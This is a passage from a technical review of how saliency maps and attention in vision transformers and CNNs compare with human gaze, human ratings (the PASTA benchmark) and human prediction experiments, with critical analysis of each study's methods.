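In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) kept the architecture the same and varied the training method. They trained 36 vision transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers on ImageNet. Half learned from class labels and half with DINO, which uses no labels and teaches a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

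Yamamoto and colleagues showed the networks individual frames from videos that people had watched in earlier eye-tracking studies. For each attention head, they treated the brightest point of its map as the place where it "looked". They then measured the distance between two viewers $i$ and $j$, whether people or attention heads, as

$$d_{ij}=\operatorname{median}_t\,\lVert v_i(t)-v_j(t)\rVert ,$$

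where $v_i(t)$ is the position of viewer $i$'s gaze at time $t$. Because only the brightest point counts, a diffuse map gets no credit for covering more of the frame.

In one video set, the 12-layer DINO networks were the only group of transformers whose best heads did not differ significantly from typical adults. The networks trained on labels were much further from the adults. Some heads in the DINO networks focused on key points such as the main character's eyes, others covered whole figures, and about a fifth attended mainly to the background.

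The same architecture can therefore agree with gaze much more or less depending on its training objective, as it did with click-based maps. The ViT-Base that Stefani and colleagues tested was an ordinary classifier, so we can't infer from its scores how closely transformers in general can match people.

A 12-layer network of this size has 72 attention heads, and the comparison used the ones that best matched human gaze. Heads were selected this way for both training methods, so selection alone wouldn't favour DINO. But even if one head's attention resembles human gaze, the whole network doesn't necessarily rely on what that head attends to.

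### Training a transformer on fixation maps

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a ViT-B/16 classifier to produce attention maps more like people's. The human maps came from SALICON, which uses mouse data in place of eye tracking. Knights allowed only the self-attention weights to change and minimised

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(z,z_0)+\lambda\,D(P,Q).$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the network's final classification token $z$ and its original value $z_0$, which helps keep the network's answers from changing. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attention rollout map $P$ and the human map $Q$, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

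The tuned network's rollout maps moved closer to the human maps on all five of Knights's measures. A control network trained on shuffled human maps, which paired each photograph with a map from another, improved less. The shuffled maps still contained the usual centre bias, so the difference between the two networks shows that the tuned one learned something about individual photographs.

The changes were small compared with the remaining gap to people. Measured by entropy, the average rollout map's coverage fell from the equivalent of 87 percent of the image to 85 percent, compared with 65 percent for the human maps. The network also went from slightly favouring large objects to slightly favouring small ones, as people do. A network that copied the human maps used in training would pick up the same preference, because those maps also favour small objects. This weakens Knights's argument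 that the reversal is hard to explain as mere copying.

Classification accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs. The training pushed the network to change its attention map while keeping the same final token. Rollout uses attention weights and does not account for the information the tokens carry, so its map could become more human-like even if the classifier still relied on nearly the same evidence. A deletion test before and after tuning would show whether the evidence changed too.

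Knights then tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM in place of rollout, but the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights suggests that the transformer did better because its attention weights are separate from the rest of its processing, so training can adjust them without damaging what the network has learned.

That is possible, but the two procedures differed in other ways. Knights updated the whole last block of ResNet-50, reduced $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 and halved the learning rate. ResNet-50 also got worse at what the second term was meant to improve, which suggests that the training went wrong. The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues had succeeded with ResNet-50, which is a counterexample to the idea that convolution is the obstacle.

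### Changing the explanation instead of the network

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, used gaze to train the explanation method and left the network unchanged. Their method resembles Grad-CAM, but it multiplies the gradients and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. For a classifier, the map is

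$$S=G_2*\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\big(G_1*\varphi_\alpha(\nabla A^k)\big)\odot\varphi_\beta(A^k)\Big),$$

where $A^k$ is a feature map, $\nabla A^k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to it, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are Gaussian blurs. The function

$$\varphi_\alpha(t)=\alpha^+\max(t,0)+\alpha^-\min(t,0)$$

scales positive and negative values separately. Each blur has a learned width and strength, and each of the two $\varphi$ functions has two learned weights. That makes eight parameters, which Liu and colleagues chose to make the maps as similar as possible to human fixation maps.

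Liu and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, and on two object detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, which find vehicles in driving scenes. For the classifiers, the maps became more like human gaze but usually slightly less faithful in deletion and insertion tests. (An insertion test adds the highest-ranked parts to an empty image and records how the score rises.) For the detectors, the maps became both more like human gaze and more faithful, except in a deletion test on Faster R-CNN that the researchers consider unreliable.

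Both results are consistent with what Liu and colleagues found when they treated the fixation maps themselves as explanations and ran the same tests on them. The fixation maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM for the classifiers. For the detectors, they were more faithful than the existing methods in most cases, even though the participants knew nothing about the networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors use similar features, which existing explanation methods fail to capture.

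Smoothness may account for much of this. For YOLOv5s, blurring alone raised the correlation with gaze from 0.36 to 0.67, and the full method raised it to 0.69. The insertion score rose from 0.010 to 0.081 with blurring alone and to 0.084 with the full method. Fixation maps are already blurred, so they have the same advantage. Liu and colleagues learned the width of the blur from human data, but they could also have chosen it to maximise faithfulness directly, as Muzellec and colleagues did when they filtered noise out of gradient maps.

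Similarity to gaze also predicted faithfulness poorly for individual driving scenes. Its correlation with the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, and it did not correlate significantly with the deletion score for either model.

The learned weights also change what the maps mean, because in both detectors they turned negative values into positive ones. Suppose a cell has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −2, so that more activation would lower the score. With $\alpha^-=-1$ and the activation unchanged, the cell contributes +6 to the map. A viewer could easily mistake this evidence against a vehicle for evidence in favour of one.

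### What gaze leaves out

People can use parts of a picture without looking directly at them. They see most sharply at the point of fixation, but they also take in coarse information from the surroundings. In Kashef Al-Ghetaa's experiment, people saw each masked photograph for only a tenth of a second, too short a time to look around. A fixation map of that experiment would show little more than a dot, although people could use everything that was visible.

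Christian and colleagues also compared their attention maps with brain scans of people who kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph while deciding whether they had seen it before. A fixation map would be useless here too, because it would be the same for every photograph. The results differed from those for gaze. The encoder strongly affected how well the maps predicted brain activity, but the type of decoder made no difference on average.

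People also fixate on things that don't influence their answer. Someone searching a street scene for vehicles may look at a rubbish bin just long enough to rule it out. A radiologist may spend a long time on a shadow that turns out to be harmless. Fixation maps that weight each point by viewing time make areas like that shadow look especially important.

Where people look also depends on what they are asked to do. In their work on classifiers, Liu and colleagues used gaze data from one task in which people named the object in a photograph and another in which they explained why a label fitted the same photograph. Gaze during explanation was more similar to the Grad-CAM maps and did better in the faithfulness tests, probably because people need only enough information to name an object but look for everything relevant when explaining. The same saliency map can therefore seem more or less human-like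 depending on the instructions people were given.

Gaze is still informative. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, people could usually recognise a scene from the most fixated 5 percent of the photograph. Researchers could test whether people also use the rest by covering rarely fixated regions and measuring whether recognition becomes slower or less accurate, much as occlusion is used to test a network.

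## Human ratings of explanations across methods and architectures

Clicks and gaze show which parts of an image matter to people. Researchers can also ask people to rate saliency maps directly. Ratings are easy enough to collect that one study can cover many methods and several networks. But they mainly measure plausibility, and they depend on how researchers draw the map.

### The PASTA dataset

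Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of such ratings, called PASTA, for *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They took 250 images from each of four collections: indoor scenes, common objects and animals, monuments, and a mixture of cats, dogs and cars. They applied 20 explanation methods to seven networks. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other six score named concepts, such as "wheel" or "pointed arch".

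Most methods work on several networks, which gave 46 method-network pairs. For each image, people rated explanations from about 21 of these pairs. Each of the 21,100 explanations received ratings from five annotators, who answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 633,000 ratings. The 24 annotators were 19 to 37 years old, lived in India, and received training in deep learning and explanation methods. The paper reports 147 explanations per annotator, but the totals imply about 4,400.

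The first question, "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?", is close to a definition of plausibility. The second was whether the explanation "can be trusted", which sounds more like faithfulness, but annotators could not check what the network had used. Their average answers to the two questions were almost identical, so the second question evidently measured plausibility too.

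The third and fourth questions measured clarity by asking annotators whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether people of different ages, genders and cultures could understand it. For the last two questions, annotators compared explanations before and after a change to the image. A good explanation should change little when a light alteration leaves the prediction the same, and a lot when a strong alteration changes the prediction.

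Explanations averaged 3.46 for ease of understanding but 2.83 for consistency with the annotator's own explanation. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this gap as a sign that current methods don't convey well how a model behaves. But a network may behave in ways people don't expect, and a faithful map could then be clear and still get a low rating for consistency.

### Ratings by method and network

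An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), gives the average rating for each pairing. The table shows answers to the first question for nine of the saliency methods. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, classified the images without further training, while ResNet50 and ViT-B were trained separately on each collection.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
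|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | |
| Deep feature factorization | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Score-CAM | 3.32 | 3.19 | |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| EigenGradCAM | 3.09 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| Ablation-CAM | 2.71 | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and the intermediate layers, had the highest rating of all on ResNet50 and one of the lowest on ViT-B. Ratings varied much less between networks for deep feature factorization and EigenCAM, which both break a network's activations down into a few main patterns.

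The average rating across the 11 saliency methods applied to all three networks was about 3.1 for ResNet50, 2.6 for ViT-B and 2.7 for CLIP. Each pairing of method and network had ratings for roughly 460 explanations, so Grad-CAM's drop of 0.59 from ResNet50 to ViT-B is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also report that annotators tended to prefer LIME and SHAP, based on how often each method appeared among an annotator's 12 favourites. The average ratings don't support this preference for LIME, whose maps of ResNet50 were rated lowest of any saliency method on that network.

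### Why ResNet50's maps did better

Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that many explanation methods may be biased towards ResNet50 because researchers developed them on it. People rated LIME and SHAP, which need only the network's outputs, higher on ViT-B than on ResNet50. This makes it less likely that ResNet50's advantage with other methods comes from relying on more human-like evidence than the transformers do, since that advantage should appear with any reasonably faithful method.

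EigenCAM and EigenGradCAM differ mainly in that EigenGradCAM also uses gradients. On ResNet50, their ratings were almost the same (3.12 and 3.09), but on ViT-B, EigenGradCAM scored 2.00 and EigenCAM scored 3.13. Gradients therefore seem to be a major cause of the lower ratings on the transformer. They can't be the only cause, because Ablation-CAM uses no gradients and also did worse on ViT-B.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also measured how much each map changed when they added noise to the image. Across the 13 methods applied to both ResNet50 and ViT-B, those whose maps became less stable on ViT-B tended to have larger drops in their ratings (a correlation of −0.63 between the two changes). Annotators did not see the noisy versions when they answered the first question, but a map that changes erratically with the input may also look erratic.

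The evidence therefore supports the suggestion that many methods fit ResNet50 better than ViT-B, but it doesn't show that this is because they were designed for convolutional networks. EigenCAM was too, and it works about equally well on all three models. The more likely cause is that self-attention mixes information across the grid cells, which makes gradient-weighted maps less suitable.

Ratings can also fail to reveal whether an explanation depends on the class the network predicted. EigenCAM, which finds the strongest pattern in the activations, did well even though, like attention rollout, it doesn't use the predicted class. Annotators saw one prediction at a time, so they would rarely have noticed.

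PASTA comes close to a crossed design, which would separate the effects of method and architecture, and it finds a strong interaction between them. But it uses only one trained copy each of ResNet50 and ViT-B per collection, and CLIP differs from both in training as well as architecture.

### Ratings and faithfulness

Kazmierczak and colleagues found almost no relationship between ratings and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by altering pixels and recording the average change in the network's confidence. With $\Delta_{\text{low}}$ for the change after altering pixels that the map ranks low, and $\Delta_{\text{high}}$ for pixels that it ranks high, the score is

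$$F=\frac{2sn}{s+n},\qquad s=e^{-\Delta_{\text{low}}},\qquad n=1-e^{-\Delta_{\text{high}}}.$$

A map scores well if altering the low-ranked pixels makes no difference and altering the high-ranked ones makes a large difference. The correlation between $F$ and answers to the first question was 0.03 (Pearson) or −0.05 (Spearman) with the most sophisticated way of altering the pixels, and 0.11 or 0.08 with black patches.

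These figures partly reflect a weakness of the faithfulness score. Every saliency method averaged 0.02 on ViT-B and on CLIP, compared with 0.11 to 0.15 on ResNet50. A score of 0.02 means altering the pixels marked as important changed the network's confidence by only about one percentage point. If a network barely reacts to the alterations, even a perfectly faithful map will get a low score. The scores on the two transformers therefore hardly separated good maps from bad ones, which left little meaningful variation for the ratings to correlate with.

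*Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2024) reports larger correlations, but these are also hard to interpret. The researchers asked 31 people to rate 900 heatmaps explaining ResNet50's classifications of noisy, blurred or unusually bright or dark photographs. They told the raters that a good map highlights the object when the classification is right and something else when it is wrong.

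People preferred MLFEM, which combines activations from all the convolutional layers, to Grad-CAM when ResNet50 classified an image correctly (3.24 against 2.92), but they preferred Grad-CAM when it was wrong (2.09 against 1.93). Which method scores higher in a survey could therefore depend on how many of the network's mistakes the survey includes.

Across all 900 maps, ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the insertion score and 0.44 with the deletion score. Yu and colleagues define a lower deletion score as better, so the positive correlation with that score means that people tended to prefer maps that did worse on the deletion test. Yu and colleagues, however, treat both correlations as limited agreement between people and automated tests.

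The network's confidence may explain both results. Insertion and deletion scores are areas under a curve of the class score, so both tend to be high when the network is confident. People also gave much higher ratings when the classification was correct. Comparing maps of the same photograph would remove this effect.

### Predicting the ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the PASTA ratings to train an automatic score that predicts what people would say about a new explanation. For a saliency map, they lay the heatmap over the photograph and feed the result into a pretrained vision-language network, which turns it into a list of numbers. A small network then predicts the rating from these numbers and the predicted class. They train it to minimise

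$$L=L_s+0.001\,L_{\text{mse}}+0.01\,L_r ,$$

where $L_s$ is one minus the cosine similarity between predicted and actual ratings, and $L_{\text{mse}}$ is the mean squared error. The ranking term $L_r$ averages

$$\max\big(0,\,-(\hat m_1-\hat m_2)(m_1-m_2)\big)$$

over pairs of explanations, with $m$ for the actual ratings and $\hat m$ for the predicted ones. If people gave two maps ratings of 4 and 2, and the network predicted 3 and 3.5, the penalty would be 1. Any prediction in the right order has no penalty.

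The score uses no information about the internals of the network that made the classification, so it can learn which maps look convincing for a given class but not which are faithful.

On explanations held out from training, the best version of the automatic score had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with people's answers to the first question. Individual annotators reached 0.84. That figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator is compared with the most common of five answers, one of which is their own, but the automatic score still clearly falls short of a human rater. It did much worse on clarity, with correlations of about 0.25 and 0.22 for the third and fourth questions, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for annotators.

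The held-out explanations also seem to be only partly new. Kazmierczak and colleagues kept images and methods separate between training and testing, but they counted each of the 46 pairings of method and architecture as its own method. Grad-CAM on ViT-B could therefore be in the test set while Grad-CAM on ResNet50 was in the training set.

As a further check, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared the automatic score with Yang and colleagues' ranking, which was based on predicted human maps, and described the rankings as consistent. Guided backpropagation came last by a wide margin in both. However, RISE ranked first in Yang and colleagues' work, while the automatic score placed it slightly behind Grad-CAM (3.11 against 3.15). The check also compares one prediction of human judgement with another.

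### Larger transformers

Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the automatic score to compare maps for four versions of CLIP with increasingly large vision transformers, from ViT-B to ViT-g. Activation-based maps, such as those from Grad-CAM and EigenCAM, scored lower on average as the transformer grew, with the sharpest drop between ViT-B and the next size, ViT-L. The scores of LIME and SHAP, which perturb the image, did not noticeably fall.

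The decline is a prediction about human opinion, since no one rated these maps for this comparison. It is plausible because high-norm tokens, which can highlight empty background, are more common in large transformers and would affect activation maps more than LIME or SHAP. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider these tokens the most likely explanation, but note that not all vision transformers have them. ViT-L also uses 14-pixel patches where ViT-B uses 16-pixel ones, so size is not the only difference between the two models.

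Errors on individual maps partly cancel in an average, so a score with a correlation of 0.50 could still detect a real trend. But they won't cancel if the score is systematically too high or too low for maps from large transformers, which were not in its training data. Collecting human ratings for this comparison would settle the question. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, 250 maps per network would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points with 80 percent power. That is few compared with the 21,100 explanations in PASTA.

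### Optimising a map for approval

If a program can predict which maps people will like, it can also produce them. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this with RISE, replacing the class score that weights each random mask with a mixture:

$$w=\lambda S_{\text{PASTA}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{class}} .$$

With $\lambda=0$, the result is ordinary RISE. With $\lambda=1$, the weights depend only on predicted approval, and the network's response to the masks no longer matters. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that such a map may not be useful. They show the results for two images:

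| Image | $\lambda$ | Predicted rating | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
| Renaissance building | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the home or hotel, faithfulness fell by two thirds while the predicted rating rose by 0.19 points. At $\lambda=1$, the map highlighted some new areas and left out some that the original had highlighted. A viewer would have no way of knowing that the more appealing map was less faithful to the network.

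For the Renaissance building, the rating rose by 0.33 points and measured faithfulness barely changed. However, the map at $\lambda=1$ was made without using the network's responses to the masks, so the faithfulness measure may not distinguish this map from the original. Two images are too few to establish how often higher ratings come with lower faithfulness, and whether better-rated maps help people predict a model's behavior is a separate question.

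Kazmierczak and colleagues also noticed that the automatic score is higher for explanations that highlight large areas. This may be a quirk of the score, but people have a similar preference for large areas.

### Heatmaps, contours and masks

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, kept the explanation method (Grad-CAM) and the network (ResNet-50) the same and varied how they displayed the maps. They used a heatmap with continuous colours, five contour lines, or a mask that showed only the area above some threshold.

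Ninety people took part, 30 for each type of display. In each of 60 trials, they saw a photograph with the object outlined and nine versions of one saliency map, drawn with different settings. They selected all the versions that captured the object well, and were allowed to select none.

Zhao and colleagues chose maps that matched the object imperfectly. With $G$ for the area of the object and $S$ for the highlighted area, they used two measures:

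$$\text{object covered}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{highlight on object}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|}.$$

A map covered too much if the first value was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25, as with a patch over a whole bird and much of the surrounding sky. It covered too little if the first value was at most 0.25 and the second at least 0.75, as with a small patch on the bird's wing.

People were more tolerant of maps that covered too much, accepting 3.59 of the nine versions on average, compared with 2.41 for maps that covered too little. For maps that covered too much, people accepted 4.24 versions with contours and 3.90 with heatmaps, but only 2.63 with masks. Colours and contour lines show that the outer part of a patch is less important, so people can disregard it. A mask doesn't show differences in importance, so any sky it includes looks as important as the bird.

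The type of display made little difference to acceptance when a map matched the object badly. As the match improved, acceptance rose almost twice as fast with heatmaps and contours as with masks. For example, one participant accepted six heatmap versions of a map for a polar bear, while another accepted only three mask versions of the same map. The mask split the bear into two pieces, while the heatmap still showed a faint connection between them.

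This tolerance could distort comparisons between architectures. A coarse grid produces patches that extend past the edge of an object, which people tend to forgive. A finer map might highlight only a bird's beak and get a lower rating, even if the beak is all the network used. But coarseness probably doesn't explain ResNet50's advantage with Grad-CAM in PASTA, because ResNet50's maps were more concentrated than ViT-B's on average.

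The participants judged whether a map matched an object, without reference to the network's prediction. The results therefore show how people read the maps, which affects any later judgement about the explanation.

### Misreading highlighted words

People can misread an explanation even when their task is to report what it shows. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* with words highlighted in red, using deeper shades for words that were more important to the model. Fifty crowdworkers each read 150 short English reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model.

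The highlights were random, and there was no real model whose reasoning people could guess, so their ratings should have depended only on the colour. Colour had by far the strongest effect, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower for words in longer sentences and rose over the course of the experiment.

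The question was about the model, but participants' own opinions also affected their answers. They gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, which they would have used themselves to judge a review. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with German sentences and a fact-checking task, then with English reviews and highlights from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but most other effects appeared in only one or two. Replacing the coloured backgrounds with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the drift over time.

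They did not test images, but similar problems seem likely. A large LIME superpixel may look more important than a small one of the same colour, much as long words look more important than short ones. People may also discount a highlighted patch of sky because they would not use it to recognise an aeroplane. If so, even asking people only what the network used would partly measure how plausible they find the explanation.

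### Running a survey on ResNet explanations

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, August 2026) describes a survey in which some of these problems arose. Zofia Frackowiak designed the survey for a master's thesis at Poznan University of Technology. It compared three methods for explaining a ResNet's animal classifications: RISE, ProtoPNet and ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts.

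Frackowiak first piloted the survey on a small group. The available software drew the three methods' saliency maps in very different styles, which confused the participants and made the methods hard to compare. She redrew all the maps in the same style, with a coloured outline and a clearer highlight. The pilot also led her to choose ten familiar animals, such as elephants, zebras and pandas, so that respondents could judge whether a map included the right features.

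In the final survey, 148 people saw up to six unlabelled explanations for each photograph and picked at most two. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. The order varied by animal. ProtoPNet's lead was largest for zebras, pandas and tigers, while ACE ranked first for bison and almost tied for elephants. Respondents with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without it preferred ACE.

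Respondents also named the features they considered most important for recognising each animal, and their choices of map often matched these answers. Those who named an elephant's trunk tended to choose ACE, and those who named a tiger's or zebra's stripes tended to choose ProtoPNet. PASTA's first question was directly about this kind of match, but Frackowiak's respondents seem to have looked for it when asked only to choose the best explanations.

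Drawing the maps in the same style made the comparison fairer, but it required choosing a threshold for the outlines. A low threshold enlarges the highlighted area, and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that people would mind an area that is too large less than one that is too small. A threshold can also favor one method over another, since a smooth RISE map and a compact ProtoPNet patch shrink at different rates as the threshold rises. Showing each map at several thresholds would reveal whether the ranking of the methods depends on the threshold.

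## Experiments on whether people can predict a model from its saliency maps

People can rate a map highly without learning anything from it about the network. Prediction tasks test what they have learned.

### What people expect before they see a map

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect a network to decide as they would. Someone who sees a toaster in a photograph expects the network to answer "toaster". When they then see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their prediction towards the answer whose map it most resembles.

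Let $p(c)$ be a person's belief, before seeing the saliency map $P$, that the network will choose class $c$, and let $Q_c$ be the map the person would draw for that class. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$p(c\mid P)=\frac{p(c)\,\ell_c}{\sum_k p(k)\,\ell_k},\qquad \ell_c=\lambda\,e^{-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(P,\,Q_c))},$$

$$\mathrm{sim}(P,Q_c)=\frac{\sum_u P_u\,Q_{c,u}}{\sqrt{\sum_u P_u^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u Q_{c,u}^2}} .$$

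The similarity is 1 for maps that are identical up to brightness and 0 for maps that share no cell. The exponential comes from a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, under which people's tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. The constant $\lambda$ sets how steep the fall is and is the only value Yang and colleagues fitted to the data.

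With only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, the rule becomes simpler:

$$\frac{p(a\mid P)}{p(b\mid P)}=\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\;e^{\lambda\,[\mathrm{sim}(P,Q_a)-\mathrm{sim}(P,Q_b)]} .$$

Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and a person gives "quill" a 20 percent chance. The map has a similarity of 0.7 to their drawing for the quill and 0.2 to the one for the toaster. If $\lambda$ is 4, the chance they give to "quill" rises to 65 percent. If the map resembled both drawings equally, the chance would stay at 20 percent, however good the match.

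### The preregistered test

Yang and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. They used 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had misclassified 59. For each photograph, people were given the true label and a wrong one, and chose which the network had given it. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw saliency maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the important regions for the true and the wrong labels.

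Without maps, people expected the network to give the true label in 73 percent of trials, although it was right about only a third of the photographs. Maps raised the share of people's correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right. This supports the theory over the simpler account that any map makes people doubt the network, because general doubt should have caused a larger drop on the photographs the network classified correctly. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made people's predictions worse.

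The theory's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with people's answers across photographs. This analysis was not preregistered, and the correlation overstates the theory's accuracy because the predictions already include the answers of the group without maps. A better test is how much the comparison with the drawings improves the predictions. The mean squared difference between the two groups' answers was about 0.035, estimated from the reported mean and spread of the changes. Including the drawings reduced the prediction error by 0.014, or about 40 percent. Some of the remaining error is noise from having fewer than 50 people in each group.

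A weakness of the drawings is that those for the true label are outlines of the object more than explanations, because participants only had to enclose the object. For the wrong label, they had to enclose what they believed "the robot" had attended to.

### Early experiments

In a 2018 experiment, one of the oldest in Müller's review, researchers asked people what a network relied on when they already had a good idea of the answer themselves. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The captions always named the object in one version and were random in another. The researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. If a network still recognised cabs, it must have relied on the picture.

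Fifty crowdworkers saw four pictures at a time with maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. For cabs, the picture had mattered more, but workers who saw maps of the network with reliable captions thought the caption had. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The maps may have misled them because gradient maps tend to mark sharp edges, such as those in captions, even when the network doesn't rely on them.

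In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether VGG16 would find the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar examples and the network's results on them. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps of the examples. Nobody saw a map of the photograph in question, so participants couldn't get the answer from it.

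People with maps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought VGG16 was sensitive to. Among those with maps, 83.9 percent of the features named were things a map can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 percent among those without. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often.

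Participants expected VGG16 to succeed on 67.3 percent of the photographs, but it succeeded on only 42.9 percent. This fits the theory that people expect a network to recognize what they recognize. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4 percent of its successes, but only 46.9 percent of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7 percent of those where it missed one. The reported figures for participants shown saliency maps are higher, at 49.2 and 43.8 percent, so most of the maps' benefit seems to have come from better predictions of the network's errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about separate kinds of error.

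### Telling correct predictions from incorrect ones

People who work with a classifier usually see its answer and must decide whether to believe it. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this decision in *HIVE* with 950 crowdworkers, 50 in each of 19 studies. Most studies used photographs of 200 bird species, which few people can tell apart, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

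In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones. For BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three networks designed to be easier to interpret, people believed between 54 and 63 percent of the incorrect predictions.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a network even when it is wrong. But their study had no group that did the task without explanations, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people expected a correct answer 73 percent of the time without seeing any map.

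The second task showed four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own map, and people had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. In a separate question, they picked the class that they thought the network had chosen. The results for Grad-CAM on birds were:

| | Network correct | Network incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
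| Picked the network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network was wrong, people identified its choice about half the time but identified the correct species no more often than chance. People could therefore learn something about the network's choice from Grad-CAM's maps, but not whether it was right. On everyday ImageNet photographs, people picked the correct class 51.2 percent of the time when the network was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong.

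People's confidence in the prediction was almost unrelated to how well the map covered the object. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a network without explanations only if it was more accurate than one with them, by 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use and 10.9 points for a high-risk use.

Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked a similar question but told people the true label. The 139 participants saw a photograph, its label and one explanation, and judged whether AlexNet or VGG16 had classified it correctly. Half of the predictions were correct. The researchers tested five kinds of saliency map, as well as confidence scores, which show how strongly the network favoured its top three classes.

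| Explanation | Judgements correct | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 35.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 57.9% |
| Relevance propagation | 58.3% | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 21.9% |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 49.6% |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that SHAP was best at helping people question a network. People did reject most wrong predictions with SHAP, but they also rejected two thirds of the correct ones. If $h$ is the share of correct predictions that people accept and $f$ is the share of wrong ones, then with equal numbers of each,

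$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(h-f).$$

The difference $h-f$ measures how well people distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. It was 20.5 percentage points for Grad-CAM and 11.6 for SHAP, so people did this better with Grad-CAM, even though they accepted more incorrect predictions than with SHAP, whose maps mainly made people reject predictions.

This study also compared two architectures. Across all explanations, people correctly judged 61 percent of VGG16's predictions and 56 percent of AlexNet's. People's accuracy differed noticeably between the networks with confidence scores, LIME and relevance propagation, but hardly at all with Grad-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients. Both networks are convolutional, and the study used one copy of each.

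### Learning a rule from examples

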